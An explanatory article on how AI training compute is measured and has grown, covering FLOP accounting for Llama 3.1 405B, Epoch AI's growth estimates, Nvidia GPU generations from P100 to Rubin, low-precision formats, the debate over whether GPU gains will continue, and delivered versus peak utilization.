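# Hardware scaling and the role of GPUs in the growth of AI training compute

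## What training compute is and how fast it has grown

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating point, the format computers use to store fractions and very large values. The largest known training runs of 2025 took several times 10²⁶ FLOP, and the amount at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Almost all of this arithmetic runs on AI accelerators, specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia originally sold for drawing video-game images. Developers can raise training compute by using faster chips, using more of them or running them for longer, though each approach has its own limits.

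Regulators also track training compute, because models trained with more of it have tended to score better on tests. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs.

### Why the arithmetic suits GPUs

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of 16,384 numbers and passes that list through 126 layers in turn.

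Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the list by a matrix, a large table of parameters. To compute each number in the result, the chip multiplies every entry in the list by the matching entry in one column of the matrix and adds up the products. One matrix in each Llama layer has 16,384 rows and 53,248 columns, so multiplying a single token's list by it takes about 870 million multiplications and as many additions. Each layer has three matrices of that size and several smaller ones.

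None of those 53,248 sums depends on any other, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once and in any order. GPU designers fill most of the chip with small arithmetic units that all do the same operation on different numbers. An ordinary processor has far fewer such units because its designers use the space for circuits that run a few varied sequences of instructions quickly. The layers still have to run one after another, but developers process many tokens together to keep the units busy.

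Very little of the arithmetic falls outside this pattern. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the speed limits of language models on AI chips, gives formulas for the number of operations in a Llama 3 layer. It counts matrix products separately from the remaining "scalar" operations, which rescale numbers and turn scores into probabilities. For Llama 3.1 405B and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the formulas give about 6.9 billion FLOP of matrix products per token in each layer. Even if the scalar steps took ten operations for every number they touch, they would add only about 0.15%.

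### Training and inference

Running a finished model to produce output is inference, and each token costs one forward pass through the layers. Training adds a backward pass. Working from the last layer to the first, the computer calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error in the model's prediction, then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This takes two matrix products for every one in the forward pass: one gives the corrections to the parameters, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. A token therefore costs three times as much in training as in a forward pass alone. Since the forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb for language models:

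training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the data more than once, the result grows in proportion.

A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time someone uses it. The line between them blurs in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from the ones that earn a reward, so that a good deal of the training bill is inference. The measure also covers one model at a time. It leaves out the trial runs that come before, and large AI companies spend a lot of compute on those, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

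### The four factors

FLOP measures a quantity of arithmetic and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a speed, much as litres differ from litres per minute. The abbreviations invite confusion: many authors write "FLOPs" for the quantity and "FLOPS" for the speed. One identity connects the two:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training × utilization

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's stated speed for the chip. Utilization is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. It is always below 1, mainly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

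Llama 3.1 405B is the best public case for working the identity through. Meta disclosed the arithmetic, the chip and the chip-hours, and later frontier developers have stopped publishing such figures. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team put the pretraining of the model at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model card for the family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, has the time: 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPU. NVIDIA states the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number takes up 16 bits of memory. Then:

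- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 1.11 × 10¹¹ × 989 × 10¹² = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, had every chip run at its peak throughout
- 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.10 × 10²⁶ = 0.35

Utilization was about 35%. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, so the same chip-time would take 78 days with all of them running, and somewhat longer in practice.

Meta's own measurements support the 35% figure. The Llama Team recorded utilization of 38 to 43% while the run was in progress, and more than 90% of elapsed time went to useful training. Multiplying the two gives 34 to 39%. The 38 to 43% range describes a running cluster, while the 35% also includes time lost to faults and restarts, provided that Meta's chip-hours include it.

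The figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a calculation (six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens) rather than a measurement. This rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which tokens are compared with each other, because that step multiplies lists of numbers together without using any parameters. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one training sequence of this model. At 8,192 tokens a sequence, the whole run comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 9% more. With that count, utilization was 38%. The choice of peak speed affects utilization more. NVIDIA also states a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, and using it with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ count would give a utilization of 17%.

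### From two gaming cards to the present trend

The modern history of training compute begins with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to train on GPUs. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video gamers. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", applied the four factors to that run. Using 1.58 trillion FLOP/s per card and an assumed utilization of 33%, it estimated about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network directly gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 80 million times as much compute.

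OpenAI compared AlexNet with later well-known systems up to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Training compute had risen 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The researchers aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a rise of that size. When they later extended the data back to 1959, they found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012.

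That pace did not last. By OpenAI's count, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the 2020s, appeared two and a half years later, in May 2020, and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, only twice as much. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have taken several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI has since assembled a far larger dataset, now of more than 3,700 models. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold over that period. Other figures circulate, many of them also from Epoch AI. The first six rates below come from its fits to several groups of models, using data up to May 2024, and the seventh comes from its 2026 overview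 of its findings.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
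| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The growth estimates differ partly because they start from different points. Language models were small in 2017, and their developers spent three years catching up with the rest of the field, so a fit that starts in 2017 includes that catch-up as well as growth at the frontier. Starting from the AlphaGo systems gives a lower growth rate, because they used far more compute than anything else of their time, most of it on simulated games. Small statistical choices also change the result. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to models from outside China and let the line bend after five data points instead of ten, the recent slope fell from 4.8× to 4.4× a year.

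Since 2018, training compute has grown at a rate best described as slightly above 4× a year. Epoch AI found a rate of 4.17× in a separate set of 63 frontier models, with more chips, longer runs and faster chips all contributing. For language models since 2020, the best single estimate is 5× a year. Over six years, 4.2× a year compounds to about 5,500-fold growth and 5× to about 15,600-fold.

Epoch AI also checked the growth rates against individual models. Extrapolating from GPT-3's training compute at 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 5× a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

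### Estimating what developers do not disclose

The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, as are most of the recent points on the trend. Epoch AI's method depends on what is public. If a developer gives the size of the model and its training data, Epoch AI counts the operations, its preferred method. If only the hardware is known, it uses the four factors and assumes a utilization, typically 30 to 50% for a large run. For GPT-4, it had to rely on secondhand reports of the chips and training time.

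When neither approach is possible, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method on held-out models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with an actual 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model that did unusually well for its compute, was more than four times the actual figure. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use for each answer.

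Every entry in the database has a confidence label. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within about 31, each as a 90% interval. Errors of this size affect a growth rate much less than they affect the estimate for a single model. If the estimates at the recent end of a six-year trend were too high by a factor of 3, a measured growth rate of 5× a year would really be 4.2×.

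The trend is least certain for the most recent period. Epoch AI's 2026 overview still lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5× a year from there would have produced a run more than eight times as large by November 2026. Such a run may exist without being publicly known, or the largest runs may have grown more slowly than the trend. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the training that follows pretraining. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that, because the statement covers only most of the models, the largest of them, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more.

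## What changes from one GPU generation to the next

Chip designers control one of the four factors, the peak FLOP/s of each chip. Nvidia's flagship data-center GPU became about 190 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic between 2016 and 2026. The 4-bit speed of the 2026 chip, Rubin, is about 1,650 times the 16-bit speed of the 2016 chip, the P100. Both figures are correct, and much of the argument over whether chips still improve is about which one to use.

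The table lists Nvidia's own ratings, in trillions of FLOP/s. Dense ratings are for calculations that use every number in a matrix, and sparse ratings are for calculations in which the chip can skip some of them.

| Chip | Process | Dies | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 4-bit, dense | Highest sparse rating | Memory | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 1 | 21 | – | – | – | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 300 W |
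| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 1 | 125 | – | – | – | 16 or 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 300 W |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 1 | 312 | 624 (integers) | – | 1,248 (8-bit) | 40 or 80 GB | 1.6 or 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 1 | 989 | 1,979 | – | about 4,000 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 700 W |
| Blackwell, GB200 version (2024) | 4 nm | 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 (4-bit) | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
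| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 2 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 50,000 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 1,800 W |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell as the B200 for ordinary eight-GPU servers, with ratings about a tenth lower than the GB200's. The A100's 8-bit mode handled only whole numbers, which suits inference much better than training.

The Rubin row is the least settled. It follows Nvidia's preliminary data sheet from June 2026. By late October, Nvidia's product page listed the same FLOP/s ratings but a lower memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had expected the first units to reach about 20 TB/s because Nvidia had asked for memory well above the industry's standard speed and suppliers were struggling to make it. The power figure may be too low. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relayed a report that Nvidia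 had added 500 W, for a total of 2,300 W.

### Where the speed comes from

Chips compute with microscopic switches called transistors, and smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units into the same area. For decades a smaller transistor also used proportionally less power, so a denser chip ran no hotter. This relation, known as Dennard scaling, ended when heat set a limit, according to Rick Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's write-up of a 2023 talk by its chief scientist Bill Dally. Process names such as "7 nm" no longer give the size of any part of the transistor and only label successive generations of manufacturing. Density still improves, but more slowly than before. The A100 had 54 billion transistors and the H100 80 billion. Blackwell has 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026), and Rubin has 336 billion.

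Part of that rise comes from using more silicon per GPU. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a wafer, and the largest area they can expose in one shot, the reticle limit, is a little over 800 square millimetres. The V100, A100 and H100 each used a single die (one continuous piece of silicon) close to that size. Starting with Blackwell, Nvidia has joined two such dies in one package with a link fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU. Each of these GPUs therefore takes twice as much silicon to make.

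Nvidia introduced dedicated matrix units, called Tensor Cores, with the V100. Before that, each instruction told the GPU to multiply a pair of numbers and add the result to a running total, and the chip had to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers every time. The slides for Dally's talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, while a single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies two small matrices at once, which is equivalent to about 70 multiply-and-adds. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules, but the overhead is still 30, so the total energy per multiply-and-add falls from about 31 picojoules to about 2. The V100 came out one year after the P100 and had six times its 16-bit speed, with the same power and only a modest change in manufacturing process.

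As matrix arithmetic gets faster, other operations take up a larger share of the running time. One of these is softmax, a step in attention that turns scores into probabilities by computing exponentials. To keep softmax from becoming a bottleneck, NVIDIA made Rubin compute 16-bit exponentials four times as fast as the first Blackwell chips, an improvement that the peak rating does not reflect.

Lower precision has been the largest source of speed. A floating-point number divides its bits among a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its detail. The common 16-bit format uses 1, 5 and 10 bits for these. Shorter numbers take up less memory and bandwidth. They also need much smaller multipliers, because the work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. By Dally's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplier takes one-twelfth of the area and about one-fifteenth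 of the energy of a 32-bit one. Other parts of the chip shrink less, so the overall gain is usually smaller. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles the speed, and the H100 and Blackwell follow it exactly.

The H100 added 8-bit floating point, which developers have since used to train large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the H100 variant that Nvidia made for China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the training as mixed precision, with 8 bits for much of the arithmetic and more where errors would do damage. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range of sizes, so groups of numbers need scaling factors to bring them into range. Glenn Lockwood notes in *Low precision training* that the H100 left part of this work to software. Blackwell was the first of these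 GPUs to apply scaling factors to small blocks of numbers in hardware.

Four bits allow only sixteen codes. In Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, the possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. Every block of sixteen numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, a scaling factor of 0.002 turns it into 6, which the format can represent. Another number in the block, 0.010, becomes 5, which the chip has to round to 4 or 6, an error of 20%.

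Models tolerate 4-bit precision surprisingly well when they are only producing output. In Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to NVFP4 changed its score from 85 to 84 on one knowledge test and from 89 to 91 on a mathematics contest. Training at this precision is harder. Nvidia also cites a comparison between NVFP4 and MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format with blocks of 32 and coarser scaling factors. A model pretrained in MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than one pretrained in NVFP4 to reach the same loss (the measure of prediction error). Processing the extra tokens uses up a good part of the speed gained from the lower precision.

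Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have also been able to save work through sparsity. When a developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, the chip skips half the calculations, which doubles its rated speed. Developers usually do this to a model that has already been trained, so the sparse rating has little bearing on training, and Nvidia rates Rubin's training speed as dense, meaning without sparsity. Rubin adds a version for attention that keeps two of every four scores and drops the others as the model runs. Rubin's sparse rating is only 1.4 times its dense one.

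Memory is not part of the peak rating, but it limits how much of the peak a program can reach. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of short wires. HBM4, used in Rubin, doubles the width of that connection. Bandwidth has grown 30-fold since the P100, while 16-bit arithmetic speed has grown 190-fold. To stay busy, a P100 had to perform 29 operations on every byte it read from memory, and an H100 has to perform about 295.

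### What remains of the headline gains

Nvidia usually quotes each new generation's speed in a newer or more favourable format than it used for the previous one. The next table removes the effect of the format change, then the effect of the extra die.

| Step | Headline gain | Same precision, both dense | Same precision, per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 6.3× (16-bit to 8-bit) | 3.2× | 3.2× |
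| H100 to GB200 | 5× (8-bit to 4-bit) | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| GB200 to Rubin | 5× (dense to sparse 4-bit) | 3.5× at 4 and 8 bits, 1.6× at 16 bits | 3.5× at 4 and 8 bits, 1.6× at 16 bits |

The H100 was the last big improvement made on a single die. It was 3.2× as fast as the A100 and used 75% more power. Part of the speedup came from having 50% more transistors, and the rest came from a faster clock and Tensor Cores that did twice as much per clock cycle.

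Blackwell used nearly the same manufacturing process as the previous generation, so Nvidia could gain little from density. It used two dies and added a 4-bit mode, which together account for 4× of the 5× speedup over the H100. At the same precision, each die is only about 25% faster than an H100, or about 14% faster using the B200's lower rating.

The reported 5× gain from Blackwell to Rubin compares Rubin's sparse rating with Blackwell's dense one. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion FLOP/s) for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gave the same fivefold gain for inference. The gain is 2.5× if both ratings are sparse and 3.5× if both are dense. Both outlets gave the 3.5× figure for training.

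From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose only 1.6×, the same as the number of transistors. The H100, Blackwell and Rubin all deliver about 12 trillion FLOP/s per billion transistors at 16 bits, so all of the growth in 16-bit speed over four years has come from more transistors. At 8 bits, speed per billion transistors was about 25 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and 24 trillion for Blackwell, then rose to 52 trillion for Rubin.

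Nvidia says that it doubled the work each Tensor Core does per clock cycle in Rubin, but the change applies only to low-precision numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubled the speed on the H100 and Blackwell. On Rubin it raises the speed 4.4 times, close to the fourfold saving that the square rule for multipliers would allow. Nvidia most likely used most of Rubin's new transistors for 8-bit and 4-bit units and let 16-bit arithmetic grow only with the size of the chip. A developer who trains in 16 bits therefore gets less than half the improvement of one who trains in 8.

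### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, began telling audiences that GPUs were improving much faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and by extension its performance, doubles about every two years. Merritt credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with first calling this faster improvement "Huang's law". The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces the popular version to a 2020 Wall Street Journal column by Christopher Mims, who defined it as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years.

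Nvidia's figures show faster growth than that definition implies. Dally's slides show a 317-fold gain from 2012 to 2020, which means performance more than doubled every year. By 2023 he had extended the series to the H100, for a gain of about 1,000-fold in ten years, compared with the 32-fold gain that doubling every two years would have given.

Dally divided the thousandfold gain into four parts:

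- 16× from number formats, as chips moved from 32 bits to 16 and then 8
- 12.5× from complex instructions, meaning the Tensor Cores and their forerunners
- 2.5× from the manufacturing process, over four generations from 28 nm to 5 nm
- 2× from sparsity

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000. The series measures inference on one chip in whatever format was fastest at the time. It starts at 3.94 trillion operations a second for the K20X of 2012 in 32-bit floating point, passes through 16-bit formats for the P100 and V100, and ends at 4,000 trillion for the H100 in sparse 8-bit. For training, the highest rating that applies is dense 8-bit, which reduces the gain to about 500-fold. Excluding the gains from number formats and sparsity leaves a 31-fold increase, or about 1.4× a year.

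Epoch AI's measured trend lies between these. In its dataset of more than 180 accelerators from several makers, performance per chip on machine learning arithmetic has risen by roughly 1.6× a year since 2015, which compounds to about 110-fold over ten years.

| Comparison | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dally's series, 2012 to 2022 | 1,000× | 2.0× |
| The same, without number formats and sparsity | 31× | 1.4× |
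| Epoch AI's trend over ten years | about 110× | 1.6× |
| P100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 190× | 1.7× |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 4.0× | 1.4× |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | 8.8× | 1.7× |
| H100 at 8 bits to Rubin at 4 bits | 17.7× | 2.1× |

Huang's law has therefore held since 2022 for a developer who can use 4-bit numbers throughout. At a fixed 16 bits, the gain from the H100 to Rubin is 1.4× a year, the same rate that remains in Dally's decade after the same deductions. That adds up to a fourfold gain over the period, of which a factor of two comes from the second die.

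### Whether the gains can be repeated

Precision can fall only so far. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, with formats down from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and "little or no room to shrink further". Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching 1 bit, which can represent only two values. Rubin has no format below 4 bits.

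Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, went much further in "Why AGI Will Not Happen", a December 2025 essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do everything people can). He is known for his work on running models at low precision, and believes that Blackwell's hardware incorporates his findings. GPUs, he wrote, "will no longer improve meaningfully". He argued that their performance for the money peaked around 2018, and that Nvidia has since added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit precision, Tensor Cores, HBM, a unit that moves blocks of data efficiently, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision. Below 4 bits he expects only trade-offs, in which a format saves memory but computes less efficiently, or the reverse. He allowed that better HBM and cheaper packaging were still to come, and thought that improvements to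 whole racks might run out in 2026 or 2027.

The list reflects Dettmers's argument about how far data has to travel. Arithmetic takes less energy as transistors shrink, but data still has to reach the arithmetic units, and larger memories are further away. Dally's slides support this argument, showing that reading a 32-bit number from ordinary memory chips takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. Dettmers concludes that a designer could easily build a chip with an enormous peak speed but could not supply it with data fast enough to reach that speed.

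Dettmers and Dally largely agree about the past. Dally attributes 2.5× of the 1,000× gain to smaller transistors and the rest to inventions of the kind Dettmers lists. Dally thinks such inventions will continue. He pointed to sparser models, better memory circuits and numbers stored as logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Logarithms also reduce rounding error. The worst error for a 4-bit number is 9% in his logarithmic format, compared with 13% in a floating-point format and 33% for whole numbers. His group had built a test chip for 4-bit inference that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure at 8 bits. That chip measured 0.153 square millimetres and reached its best figure at very low voltage, so it shows what arithmetic units can do without the demands of a full-size GPU.

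Rubin, which Nvidia presented less than a month after the essay, is a fair test of Dettmers's main claim, and the claim fails. Nvidia made dense 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times faster without adding a number format or a die, a gain few people would call trivial. Nvidia also projects that Rubin racks will train a very large model in a month with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell racks need, although this is the seller's own forecast. Dettmers measured progress by performance per dollar, which Epoch AI finds has kept doubling about every 2.5 years, including with Blackwell.

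Other parts of his case hold up better. At 16 bits, Rubin is only as fast as its transistors would lead one to expect, and because its power rose by half, its 16-bit speed per watt is almost the same as Blackwell's. The 3.5× gain at 8 bits looks like another item for his list. Once the 8-bit units are four times as fast as the 16-bit ones, the saving from smaller multipliers is mostly used up, and Nvidia cannot repeat the gain at 8 bits. His warning about memory also fits, because bandwidth rose 2.4 to 2.8 times, depending on which of Nvidia's figures applies, while 8-bit speed rose 3.5 times. Rubin has to perform between 800 and 900 operations at 8 bits for every byte it reads, up from about 625 on Blackwell.

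Adding more silicon to each package is the only one of these improvements that Nvidia can clearly repeat. Its 2025 roadmap included Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin with four dies in a package. Adding dies makes each "chip" faster, but it uses wafers that would otherwise have made more chips, and it doesn't raise performance per die.

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers that better software could get far more out of existing chips. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and runs the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that GPUs execute. In his reply, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he said that recent training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 reach only about 20% of peak speed, and that inference is often in single digits. He added that developers could move to 4-bit training, and that current models are a "lagging indicator"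 because they were trained on older hardware. The two men debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data between memory and processor.

Fu's first point does not contradict Dettmers, since it concerns how well people use chips, not whether the chips get better. The gains from better use are also limited, because going from 20% to 40% of peak only doubles the useful work and no run gets near 100%. Some of the apparent room for improvement comes from the choice of peak. The Llama 3.1 run's 35% utilization halves when measured against the H100's 8-bit peak.

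Rubin's dense 4-bit rating is exactly double its 8-bit rating, so training in 4-bit would be at most twice as fast as training in 8-bit. If a model needed 36% more tokens, as in the MXFP4 comparison, the gain would shrink to about 1.5×.

Dettmers's point about lag is the strongest of the three, and Rubin's ratings support it. At 8 bits, one Rubin GPU has nearly nine times the peak speed of an H100, the Hopper chip used to train Llama 3.1. If he were right and Nvidia never improved a GPU again, developers moving from Hopper to Rubin would still have most of that gain ahead of them, to the extent that memory can keep up.

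## Advertised speed, delivered speed and the H100-equivalent

A chip reaches its peak FLOP/s only if every arithmetic unit has numbers to work on in every clock cycle. Large training runs reach about a third of that peak. Llama 3.1 405B reached 35% on H100s, and newer chips do little better. In mid-2026, NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, at 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which is 33% of the chip's 8-bit peak of about 5,000 trillion. Three months earlier the same chips had delivered 1,298 trillion, or 26%, and the gain came entirely from software.

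### Waiting for memory

How much the wait for memory slows a task depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it reads, a ratio that engineers call arithmetic intensity. The task can go no faster than the lower of two limits:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (FLOP per byte × memory bandwidth)

Computer architects call this the roofline model. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line while bandwidth sets it, then stays flat at the peak speed. For an H100 working in 8 bits, the line flattens at about 590 FLOP per byte.

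Suppose one H100 is generating text for one user with a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. For each new token, the chip must read all 70 GB of parameters and perform one multiplication and one addition per parameter. That is 140 billion FLOP, or 2 FLOP per byte read.

- Reading: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 140 billion ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s = 0.07 milliseconds

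The chip produces about 48 tokens a second and reaches 0.3% of its peak. Faster arithmetic would not increase its output, but serving 32 users together would, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. This raises intensity to 64 FLOP per byte and brings the chip to 11% of its peak. But each user also adds data that the chip must hold in memory, and the parameters leave only 10 GB of the H100's 80 GB free.

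Nvidia's H200 is a test of this reasoning because it has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more and faster memory, 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. In the example it would produce 69 tokens a second, 1.4 times as many as the H100. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* puts the real gain at up to 1.9× on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Bandwidth explains 1.4× of that, and the rest most likely comes from the larger memory, which has room for more users at once.

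Training avoids the worst of this because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. Some steps still perform few operations per byte, such as adding two lists of numbers. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which hold many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so fewer tokens share each block. NVIDIA merged some of the memory-heavy steps with matrix products, so that the data stayed on the chip, and stopped the GPU from waiting for instructions from the server's CPU. These changes made DeepSeek-V3 train about 8% faster and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS 20B, 93% faster.

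### Waiting for other chips, and failures

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers often split its layers into consecutive stages, each run by a different group of chips. Each group passes its results to the next, and the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole process. DeepSeek-V3 does not divide evenly because its first and last layers differ from the others. NVIDIA saved 4% of the running time by balancing the stages to within 1%. Chips also have to send tokens to whichever chips hold the right experts, and NVIDIA gained another 8% by scheduling nearly all of that traffic to run while the chips were computing.

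Reinforcement learning adds another kind of waiting, because the chips that update the model need generated answers to learn from. In a test on 640 of its Ironwood accelerators, Google ran answer generation and learning at the same time and kept the training chips' waiting below 3%.

Failures reduce delivered speed further. Meta's Llama Team counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. After each one, the team had to restart from the last saved copy of the model and redo the work done since. If GPUs failed at the same rate in a run on 100,000 of them, the run would stop about every half hour. To limit the disruption, NVIDIA recommends leaving part of each 72-GPU Blackwell rack out of any one job, and its own 2,496-GPU benchmark run used 64 GPUs per rack. The buyer still pays for the eight spare GPUs, 11% of the rack, but they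 are not counted in the utilization of the running chips.

### Gains that the benchmarks measured

Because utilization varies so much, measuring the gain from a new chip requires timing it on real work. The best public timings come from *MLPerf Training*, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, in which companies train the same models to the same target quality. The table compares equal numbers of GPUs. Its last column gives the rise in dense peak speed, at the precision the companies used where that is known.

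| Step | Test | GPUs on each side | Measured gain | Gain in peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200, both in 8-bit (June 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 512 | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| H100 in 8-bit to GB200 in 4-bit (November 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 512 | 3.2× | 5× |
| H100 in 8-bit to GB300 in 4-bit (November 2025) | Llama 3.1 405B | 512 | 4.2× | 7.6× |
| GB200 to Rubin (November 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 2.7× | 3.5× |
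| GB200 to Rubin (November 2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.9× | 3.5× |
| GB300 to Rubin (November 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 1.9× | 3.5× at 8 bits, 2.3× at 4 bits |
| GB300 to Rubin (November 2026) | Six other tests | 64 to 128 | 1.4–1.6× | 3.5× at 8 bits, 2.3× at 4 bits |

Blackwell came close to its rated advantage over the H100 when both chips used 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA reported that training took 269 minutes on 512 H100s and 121 minutes on 512 GB200s. The 4-bit results fell much further short of the rating. Moving from 8 bits to 4 doubles peak speed, but NVIDIA got at most 1.4× the performance from the same kind of GPU, and other software improvements contributed to that gain. Even if faster arithmetic produced the whole gain, the work it sped up had taken less than 60% of the earlier running time. The rest of the work ran no faster than before. NVIDIA said it also returned to 8 bits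 for the last few training steps to protect accuracy.

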